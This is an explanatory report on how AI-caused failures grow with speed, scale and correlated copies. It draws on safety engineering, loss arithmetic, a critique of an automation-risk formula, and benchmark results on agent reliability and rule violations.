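# AI-caused failures at growing speed and scale, and how to analyse their risk

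## What counts as an AI-caused failure, and why complex systems fail

An AI-caused failure occurs when an AI system, or the way people have arranged their work around one, leads to a result that nobody responsible for the system wanted. Most such failures have ordinary causes, such as a wrong instruction, missing information, or software that runs as written in a situation its designers didn't foresee. AI systems differ from people mainly in acting faster, running in many copies at once, and often working for a long time without anyone checking. The ideas for studying how these failures unfold come largely from safety engineering and the sociology of accidents, fields that developed around nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works.

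### One mistake at two speeds

Suppose an electricity supplier cuts off customers who have fallen three months behind on their bills, except those who run medical equipment at home. Somebody rewrites the instructions and leaves out the exception. At nine on Monday, a clerk and an AI agent start on separate piles of overdue accounts. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, over several steps, towards a goal someone has set. This one uses the switch in each customer's smart meter. About one account in fifty belongs to a household that the old rule protected. The clerk processes six accounts an hour, and the agent processes 1,800. By noon the clerk has ordered 18 disconnections, probably none of them for protected households. The agent has ordered 5,400, and about 108 of them are wrong.

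The two are equally bad per decision. Both piles contain the same failure, in which the system did something that the people responsible for it did not want. A *loss* is an outcome they regard as unacceptable, here harm to a patient whose ventilator stops. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. An active disconnection order for a home with a ventilator is a hazard, and it leads to a loss if the backup battery is flat.

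The *speed* of a failure is the number of harmful actions per unit of time, which was 36 an hour for the agent and about one a working day for the clerk. Its *scale* is how many people, machines or decisions one fault reaches. The *time to stop* runs from the first harmful action to the last. Suppose a relative telephones at 11:00, nearly two hours after the first harmful action, a manager agrees at 11:40 that something is wrong, and an engineer works out how to halt the agent and does so at noon. Detection took nearly two hours, the decision forty minutes and the halting twenty. *Autonomy* is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next, which for the agent was 5,400 accounts. The clerk might have stopped at the first file with "ventilator" in the notes. A good agent might have stopped there too, but nobody had arranged for a person to be told if it did.

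No one in the story meant harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The supplier's accident fits best under malfunctions, though "malfunction" is an awkward word for an agent that followed its instructions.

### What "AI-caused" can mean

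In the supplier's case, the AI took the harmful action itself. If the agent only recommended disconnections and a clerk approved each one, a person would be taking the harmful action on an AI's advice. The approval would count as human involvement on paper, however little attention the clerk gave it. In a third arrangement, the agent only chases unpaid bills, but it works so fast that the disconnections desk receives four times as many accounts as before with the same staff, and a tired clerk cuts off the wrong home. AI played no part in that decision, but it changed the pace of work around the system that failed.

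Claims that an AI caused a failure through direct action, advice or pace need different evidence. A log shows whether an AI took the action. To show that advice caused a loss, an investigator has to work out what the person would have done without it. A claim about pace needs a comparison with how the department ran before the pace changed. Failures caused by pace are the easiest to miss because nobody records them as AI incidents. Incident counts that combine all three are therefore hard to interpret.

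### An accurate part in an unsafe whole

Suppose the supplier tests its agent on Tuesday by comparing a sample of decisions with the written instructions, and finds no errors. The result is correct, but it covers only one component. Analysing the system means examining whether the whole arrangement of people, software and rules can stay safe. That includes checking who is allowed to rewrite the instructions, who reads them before they go live, where a relative's phone call ends up, and who has the authority to switch the agent off.

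Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, distinguish reliability from safety, which people confuse in everyday speech. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. An engineer can assess the reliability of a single valve in a nuclear plant by examining it, but "the safety of the valve" is meaningless because safety depends on how the valve relates to the rest of the plant.

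The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed on Mars even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software treated those signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The designers had failed to account for how the legs and the software would interact. Conversely, a system can be safe with unreliable parts if no part's failure creates a hazard.

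Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, carries the point over to AI: a well-performing model is not sufficient for safety, and not always necessary either. Dobbe's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. Look at the components and you find faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system. The US House of Representatives also found financial pressure to match a rival Airbus, faulty assumptions about how pilots would perform, concealment inside Boeing, and too much Boeing influence over its own oversight. (The software was conventional automation, so the case is evidence about how companies introduce automation and says little about how AI models err.)

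The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. By this definition, the supplier's agent carries about three hundred times the clerk's risk at the same error rate because it does more work.

### Accidents that nobody could have stopped

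After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow came to think that such accidents are unavoidable in some systems. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) bases this argument on two properties of those systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the first, *interactive complexity*, as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second, *tight coupling*, means that parts depend on each other so directly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can interrupt it. Interactive complexity lets two small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the effects spread in a *cascade*, where one failure causes the next.

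The encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* gives the example of two component failures, one that starts a fire and one that silences the fire alarm. Even together, these do not make a normal accident if people have time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Coupling therefore depends partly on how quickly people can intervene. A process that takes an hour to go wrong is loosely coupled if an alert crew is watching it, but tightly coupled if staff read its error reports only once a week.

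Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Chernobyl and Fukushima don't qualify, Fukushima because its operating company had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Yet a year earlier, Perrow (2011) had used Fukushima to illustrate the cascading disasters that normal accidents produce. The company's admissions in between explain the change, but the change also shows how hard it is to apply the label from outside. Calling an AI failure a normal accident therefore requires first finding out whether anyone had ignored a warning.

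Perrow's advice is less fatalistic than his theory sounds. He says designers should divide a system into modules where they can, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. If they can't, and an accident could be catastrophic, he thinks society should abandon the technology, and he puts existing nuclear plants in this group. In the book's closing passage, reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, he sorts the warnings from catastrophes into "abandon this", "redesign this" and "regulate this".

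### Organisations with very few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, answered by pointing to organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants. The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Human error* (2000) that these high-reliability organisations follow an ordinary hierarchy in routine times, hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency, and revert afterwards. They expect errors and rehearse for them. When something goes wrong, they try to reform the system rather than just make a local repair. The practical conclusion is to build such organisations, where people report near misses honestly and those closest to the work have real authority.

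Leveson and colleagues accept that these organisations have good safety records but doubt that their habits explain them. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. It has separate sectors, separate phases of flight and ample space between aircraft, so a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers watched them in peacetime, when a captain can put off flying in bad weather with few consequences. Studying only organisations with good records also cannot show that their habits produced those records. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

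La Porte and a co-author themselves reported that people in these organisations know nearly everything technical about what they do, and that the technology changes slowly. This is the most troublesome finding for AI, because a company that replaces the model behind its agent several times a year has neither advantage.

One practice that does carry over is letting anyone stop an operation, provided that stopping is safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues note that this works because the seaman's authority only allows a move to a state that is already safe. At a busy airport, by contrast, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. A button that lets any employee halt an AI agent depends on the same condition. Halting the supplier's agent at eleven would have hurt nobody,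 but halting an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records might hurt someone.

### Defences with holes in them

Reason's own theory is that a hazardous system has many layers of defences, some mechanical, some human and some procedural. He compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are opened by *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work. The rest come from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have left in the system, perhaps years before. The omission of the exception from the supplier's instructions is a latent condition that existed before either pile of accounts.

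Data from the nuclear industry support the emphasis on latent conditions. An industry institute analysed 180 event reports from 1983–84 and identified 387 root causes. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributes only about 8% of them to operators, and most of the others to maintenance or to decisions made higher in the organisation. The data are old and come from one industry, but the practical conclusion does not depend on the exact share. People can find and remove latent conditions before an accident, whereas the particular slip that triggers one is hard to foresee. Retraining a model after each bad output would leave in place the latent conditions that lead to more of them.

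Reason also conceded that the idea, then a medical metaphor of "resident pathogens", was "far from being a workable theory". If investigators can recognise latent failures only after an accident, they can use the metaphor to explain any accident but not to prevent one.

Layers of checks also protect less when they miss the same errors. If three independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, together they let through one in a million, but if they share a blind spot they let through close to one in a hundred. In health care, layers fail together more often than they would if they were independent, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, a page from the US agency for health-care quality. Failures that tend to occur together because systems share a model, data, a tool or an update are called *correlated failures*. An obvious place to look for them is where an AI agent's work is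 reviewed by a second copy of the same model.

### Safety as control

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classifies the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model and warns that the accident model used in an analysis affects its results. For example, an investigator who looks only for broken parts and human slips will struggle to explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

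Nancy Leveson, an engineer, instead treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system has to stay within certain limits, such as never having the power on while the access door is open, or keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. The *control structure* is the arrangement of people, organisations and machines that command one another and receive feedback, and it is meant to enforce those limits. An accident means that it failed to do so, and the reason may be that a part broke or that a controller had a mistaken understanding of the process. In one example from Leveson and colleagues, a health minister hears no reports of bad water and concludes that the town's water is fine. The supplier's managers were in the same position until eleven o'clock.

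Control structures also decay under pressure from budgets and deadlines, until a small deviation can cause a disaster. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, attempts to hurry development improved the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe. The gain was small mostly because of rework. This is a reason to map who controls what, and to make sure that every limit has an enforcer with enough feedback to know whether it holds. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for doing this.

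### Design it differently, or do not build it

Perrow and Leveson both think complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of failure, and both distrust redundancy, the duplication of parts and checks, as a cure. In 1966 a safety feature that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan caused an accident. The feature, a piece of zirconium, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

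Perrow argues that extra protection adds complexity, so the only way to remove the danger of some systems is not to build them. Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy adds complexity, but reply that better tools do not. Engineers can substitute a harmless material, decouple the parts, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous combination of states. They also do not need to foresee every cause of an accident. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without a complete list of the ways it might sink.

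The historical record counts against part of Perrow's case. Perrow's chart of industries puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner and rates refineries and mines as less dangerous. Yet Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and that airliners seldom crash, while refineries and mines have bad records. This damages the chart more than the thesis, because Perrow claimed that such accidents must come eventually, not that they come often. Sixty years without one cannot refute that claim, but the thesis is weakened by the difficulty of saying what evidence could.

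The remaining dispute is about how much a safer design has to give up. Dulac and colleagues write that simpler, decoupled designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, with some sacrifice of function and efficiency. For the electricity supplier the sacrifice is modest. It could hold every order for a day, warn the customer, and let the agent issue no more than fifty orders before a person checks them. On average one of the fifty would be wrong, and the household would have a day to object. But the agent would lose much of the speed the supplier bought it for. When speed is the whole purpose of a system, nobody may want the loosely coupled version, and the choice is again the one Perrow described, between living with the danger and doing without the system. Dulac and colleagues write that engineers can inform a decision about how much risk is acceptable, but that the question is also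 a moral and political one.

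## Models of how losses grow with speed and scale

To judge whether checking the agent's work after every fifty orders is worth the lost speed, the electricity supplier needs a rough estimate of how much harm the agent could do without the check. Simple arithmetic gives this estimate, but the calculation differs for scattered mistakes, a fault that keeps repeating, and a fault that many copies share.

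### Scattered mistakes

Suppose a clerk makes 20 decisions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, with each error independent of the others. The clerk then makes 0.4 errors an hour, or about three in a working day. An agent doing the same job makes 2,000 decisions an hour and gets 0.2% wrong, which is 4 errors an hour. The agent's error rate is a tenth of the clerk's, but it makes ten times as many errors an hour because it works a hundred times as fast.

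Whether this is bad depends on how many decisions the supplier would have made anyway. If 2,000 decisions are needed, a hundred clerks would make 40 errors in the hour and the agent would make 4. The agent does more harm only if its speed leads to decisions nobody would otherwise have made, for instance because the supplier starts reviewing every account nightly instead of quarterly.

Independent errors are also fairly easy to manage. They arrive at a steady rate, so the supplier can assign enough staff to correct them. If errors average four an hour, fewer than one hour in three hundred would have more than ten.

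### A fault that repeats

Now suppose that a change to the instructions makes every decision wrong until somebody notices. The usual error rate no longer matters, and the sum becomes:

*harm = action rate × time to stop × harm per action*

If stopping takes 45 minutes, the clerk makes 15 wrong decisions and the agent makes 1,500. When a fault affects only some cases, as the supplier's missing exception did, the number of wrong decisions falls in proportion.

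Because the factors multiply, the agent does more harm than the clerk unless people stop it a hundred times as quickly, within 27 seconds, which is too soon for any relative to have telephoned. A limit on the number of actions, by contrast, caps the harm however long detection takes. If a person checks after every fifty orders, a fault can produce at most fifty wrong orders before someone has a chance to see it.

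Military analysts already had a version of this idea. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines the *damage potential* of an autonomous system as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on how hazardous its task is, how long correction takes, how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The ammunition supply caps the damage, as the limit of fifty orders does.

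Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting software. The HARM is a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar to crash into. The other two are hypothetical drones that each carry several missiles, and only one of these drones needs a person to approve each target.

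Suppose the shared software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM hits a friendly radar only if one lies within its narrow view during the short flight, and the crew can stop firing. A Harpy has far more time to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. The drone that needs approval might also hit a wrong target, but its operator can then refuse the next one. The drone that needs no approval could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. Yet all four would score the same on a test of the targeting software alone.

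The person in this comparison often cannot prevent the first mistake and serves mainly to prevent the second. To do that, they need to understand what went wrong as well as have a way to stop the system. In Scharre's account of Three Mile Island, the automatic safety systems and the operators had all reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was shut, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. A faster way to stop the system would not have helped them discover either problem sooner.

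Scharre reasoned from designs when few autonomous weapons existed, so the comparison supports the list of factors but gives no estimate of how often such failures happen. It also assumes that systems do exactly what their programmers wrote. An AI agent today may notice a problem and stop, which would shorten the time to stop, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

### Copies that fail together

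A flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical weapon, so Scharre also asks military planners to add up the damage potential of all the copies in operation. The report gives the example of eight F-22 fighter jets on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre contrasts this with people, who are too varied for thousands of them to make precisely the same mistake. That is only partly true of people who follow the same written rules. For example, the supplier's clerk and its agent both lacked the exception for medical equipment.

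Statistics can express how much sharing a flaw matters. Take *N* copies of an agent, each with a chance *p* of failing on a given day, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. On average *Np* copies fail, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, is:

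*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Suppose each of *N* copies fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two copies have correlation *r*. Each copy then adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of failures, plus *r* times that amount for each of the other *N* − 1 copies. With 1,000 copies and a 1% daily chance of failure, an average of ten fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, and a day with 40 failures almost never happens. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 32, while the average stays at ten.

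Those two figures don't determine how many copies fail on a bad day. In one pattern that fits them, a shared fault stops all 1,000 copies on one day in a thousand, and about nine copies fail independently on each of the remaining days. In another, which follows the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of clustered failures, nothing fails on about two days in three, and more than a hundred copies fail on about one day in forty. A year in which no day had more than a hundred failures would be unsurprising under the first pattern and almost impossible under the second.

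If every failure causes the same loss, correlation between failures does not change the expected total loss. It does change the total when the loss from each failure depends on how many others happen at once. For example, a supplier that can correct fifty errors a day can easily handle nine, but needs weeks to correct a thousand, which is longer than some households can wait.

Adding copies does not average the problem away either. With *r* at 0.1, the share of copies failing varies as much from day to day among a thousand copies as it would among ten independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the real value has to be measured, but the market is concentrated enough that a shared fault could affect many copies at once. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that ten model versions brought in 88% of the paid revenue in a typical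 week on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies.

### Expected loss and the level of automation

None of these sums includes the chance that somebody catches a bad decision before it takes effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add it by writing the expected loss per decision as a product:

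*expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity*

The middle factor is the *propagation probability*, the chance that a failure takes effect and causes harm once it has occurred. Severity is the size of the loss when there is harm.

The formula follows from ordinary probability and two assumptions. The average loss is the chance of harm multiplied by the average loss when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure, and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often failures occur, so P(failure) is the same however the company deploys the system. If, in addition, every wrong decision that is carried out does harm, the propagation probability is the share of wrong decisions that are carried out. A company could estimate this share by recording how many errors its reviewers catch, which makes the propagation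 probability the most practical part of the proposal.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and a loss of $50,000 for each harmful decision. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures get through, so the lender can expect 25.5 harmful decisions and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review of the larger approvals, 15% get through, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000, the lender is $950,000 better off. The lender would have to cut the model's failure rate from 3% to about 0.5% to achieve the same reduction in losses without the added review. Srivastava and Sah invented the inputs to illustrate the method, so the example is not evidence about real lenders.

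They measure how loss responds to automation with an elasticity, the percentage change in expected loss for a 1% rise in the automation level. Between the lender's two arrangements, the automation level rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the propagation probability from 0.15 to 0.85, so the average elasticity is about 0.8. They expect higher elasticities where mistakes are irreversible, as in robotic surgery, and lower ones for content recommendations, but have no measurements yet.

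The elasticity depends on how automation is scored, and automation has no natural unit. Srivastava and Sah score a system from 0 to 1 on who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures, and take the highest score as the automation level. An analyst who squared all the scores would rank the systems in the same order but get half the elasticity. The examples also break the scoring rule. A system that decides for itself scores 1 on who makes the decision, so its automation level must be 1, but the "fully automated" lender gets 0.9.

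Srivastava and Sah also conclude that companies with highly automated systems should move money from accuracy to oversight, but the formula doesn't imply this. Because it is a product, halving either factor halves the result, so the choice depends on which is cheaper to halve. A high propagation probability makes accuracy more valuable, because a larger share of errors gets through. Cutting the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 a decision at the lender without reviewers and $75 at the one with them. Oversight may still be the better investment, particularly where a company has already made the cheap improvements to its model, but showing this requires evidence about costs.

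### Where the assumptions break down

Srivastava and Sah admit that automation may affect the failure rate. A company might test a system more thoroughly because nobody will be watching it, or less thoroughly because it has come to trust automation. A system that makes more decisions also runs into more unusual cases.

The elasticity treats severity as independent of automation, which is a deeper problem. If the whole 45 minutes of the faulty instruction counts as one failure, the propagation probability is close to 1 for both the clerk and the agent, because the instruction was almost certain to cause some harm whoever followed it. The difference between the clerk's 15 wrong decisions and the agent's 1,500 is then entirely in severity. For this kind of failure, the elasticity would be near zero even though the loss grew a hundredfold. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that an agent's failures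 may compound before anyone detects them, and they list the link between automation and severity among their open questions.

The formula holds in more cases if all three factors can depend on automation. However, it then no longer separates what the model's developer controls from what the company deploying it controls, and that separation was the formula's main advantage.

The assumption that harm requires a failure is harder to fix. Leveson argues that accidents can happen without one, and gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Srivastava and Sah cite her accident model as close to their own approach, but their formula gives such accidents a probability of zero.

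This omission matters more as a company gets better at catching failures, because the formula then leaves out a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose that one in a thousand of the lender's *correct* decisions leads to harm of the usual size, perhaps because another department misreads them. That adds nearly $50 to the expected loss per decision. The lender would hardly notice this without reviewers, when the loss is already $1,275, but with reviewers the loss is $225, and the missing term would add more than a fifth.

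Defining a failure as any decision that leads to harm would make the assumption always true. But testing the model before deployment could then no longer measure P(failure), because whether a decision counted as a failure would depend on what the other department did with it.

### A probability from a single loss

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set this loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million, where $500 million is their estimate of the most the firm could have lost. They infer from this that each software release had about a 98% chance of failing.

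This confuses a loss that happened with an expected loss. An expected loss is an average over all the releases the firm might have made, including those that went smoothly, while the $440 million is the result of one that went badly. If a fire does $440,000 of damage to a house worth $500,000, it doesn't follow that the house had an 88% chance of burning. By the same method, a $45 million loss at Knight would have implied a failure probability of 10%, and any loss above $450 million a probability of more than 100%. The size of one loss is evidence about severity. To estimate how often releases fail, an investigator has to know how many of them caused no trouble, and Srivastava and Sah ask for exactly this kind of count in their plans for future research. (The 0.9 is out of place as well. It is the automation level, and the formula calls for the propagation probability, which they describe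 as near 1.)

The error also affects their advice. They calculate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss to $74 million, and that better testing, which they take to mean a failure probability of 10%, would have reduced it to $45 million. If one release in a thousand fails instead, the expected loss is $450,000 per release, and their version of oversight reduces it to $75,000. That is still a cut of five sixths, because the proportion doesn't depend on the failure probability. But they estimate that oversight costs between $1 million and $5 million a year, so a firm would need at least 3 releases a year for it to pay for itself at the low end of that range, and 14 at the high end. At a failure probability of 98%, it would have paid for itself with the first release. The advice on testing no longer makes sense, since a failure probability of 10% would be a hundred times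 higher than the firm's starting point.

### Growth in use against falling error rates

AI systems are becoming more accurate, and people are using them more. If the number of decisions grows by a factor *g* each year and the error rate falls by a factor *d*, the yearly number of errors is multiplied by *g*/*d*. It falls only if *d* is larger than *g*. For example, if use triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by 50%.

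When failures are correlated, the error rate has to fall faster to offset growth in the number of copies. With many copies, the standard deviation of the number failing is close to *N* times the square root of *p* × *r*, where *N* is the number of copies, *p* is the error rate and *r* is the correlation between failures. Doubling the number of copies doubles the standard deviation, but halving the error rate reduces it by less than a third. If the correlation stays the same, the error rate has to fall by the square of the growth in copies to keep bad days from getting worse.

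How fast AI use is growing depends on how it is measured. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Zhang and colleagues found that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. The table shows how much the error rate would have to fall each year at each growth rate. Its last column assumes that all the growth consists of more copies of the same system.

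| What grew | Growth in a year | Fall needed to keep the number of errors level | Fall needed to keep bad days level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 78% | 95% | Epoch AI |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | about 35-fold | 97% | 99.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

All of these are imperfect stand-ins for the number of decisions. Capacity can lie idle. OpenRouter serves mostly software developers who like to switch models. An agent that reads more before it acts uses more tokens for the same number of actions. The middle row is probably the most useful of the three for agents, though it still measures what the chips could do rather than what they did.

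The number of AI agents could still grow considerably. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, or nearly two billion on cheaper ones. Running nonstop, the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Demand for that many agents is uncertain and depends partly on price.

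*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

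Economists who adjust prices for quality find slower declines. Zhang and colleagues put the fall at about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts it at about 40% a year per token from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Much of the disagreement arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu estimates how list prices across the whole market relate to capability. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's cost record, too few to test the 13-fold figure. The faster rate is the relevant one for a company that wants the cheapest model able to do a fixed job.

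Besides raising volume, falling AI prices affect risk by making human checks the first place people look for savings. Suppose a person's check of a decision costs a dollar. When the AI's part costs 30 cents, the check accounts for about three quarters of the total cost. When the AI's part costs four hundredths of a cent, the check accounts for nearly all of it. Cheaper AI also makes it affordable to have a second model check the first, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

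The remaining unknown is how fast error rates are falling in real work, which is hard to measure because new model versions replace old ones so quickly. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million decisions, a company needs to see about three million decisions without a failure. One agent making 2,000 decisions an hour, day and night, would take nine weeks to make that many. On OpenRouter, a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, as developers move to newer versions whose error rates nobody has had time to measure.

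## Tests of whether more capable agents fail less often or less badly

Because companies replace AI models so quickly, most of the evidence on how agents fail comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers can give to any model. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Two agents with 80% accuracy can still differ in whether they fail the same tasks on every attempt, and in whether their failures are small slips or serious errors such as deleting files.

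### Measuring how agents fail

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for these differences on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

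They calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One consistency metric is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that grants a valid refund in three of five identical attempts scores 0.04. An agent that grants it every time scores 1, but so does one that refuses it every time, because the metric measures only whether the attempts agree.

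Robustness to rewording is an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers phrase their requests differently, the agent scores 0.75.

For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is here 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 90% confident about each of ten tasks and gets six right scores 0.67. It would have scored 0.76 by stating 60% each time.

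In the safety group, compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. A language model checks the record of each task for violations and grades them as low (weight 0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The severity score is 1 minus the average weight across tasks with a violation. An agent that breaks rules in two tasks, with one violation graded low and the other high, scores 0.375.

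Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and deliberately leave out the success rate. Leveson, by contrast, used "reliability" to mean the probability that a component meets its specification.

### Accuracy improved more than reliability

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents across the two benchmarks. The table shows the average scores of the five least accurate agents and of the five most accurate.

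| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 15% | 3% |

Accuracy more than doubles between the two groups, while reliability rises by about a sixth. That comparison exaggerates the difference in improvement, because reliability starts much closer to its maximum. The shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by about two thirds for accuracy and by a little under half for reliability.

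However, about 70% of the gain in reliability comes from predictability. This is measured with the Brier score, which improves when accuracy does, even if the agent gets no better at judging its own limits. For example, an agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.67 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.83 when it is right 80% of the time. Consistency and robustness, which depend less directly on accuracy, improved by only about 0.05 each.

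Accuracy has also risen faster than reliability over time. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the software company causaLens, puts the yearly gains on GAIA in the study's first version at about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability. That version had two flaws. Its consistency formula gave zero to any task on which the five attempts disagreed, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in their own files or online. The pattern held after the researchers fixed both flaws and added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy and one with 76% have the same reliability score, 0.82.

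Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes less. This finding is compatible with the table, which mixes models from different companies and generations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can do a task in more ways, so its attempts vary more. A company that moves to a larger model may get more correct answers but less repeatable behaviour, so two customers with the same claim get different decisions. The tests probably understate the variation in ordinary use, because the researchers switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it.

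### Rarer violations, with little evidence on severity

Stronger agents broke rules much less often. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and highest-grade violations were rare among the newest models.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining violations are milder. On GAIA, five agents have a perfect severity score of 1, which means they had no violations to grade, since even the mildest would reduce the score to 0.75. The other ten all score exactly 0.50, though their accuracy ranges from 13% to 76%. The study is good evidence that stronger agents fail less often in this way, but these scores rest on too few violations to show much about whether they fail less badly.

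Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because a rare disaster barely changes an average. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent gets 0.99 on this measure whether it makes a grave error in 1% of tasks or a trivial error in 4%. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, eliminating the grave errors would raise the overall score by only 0.0025. The researchers recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

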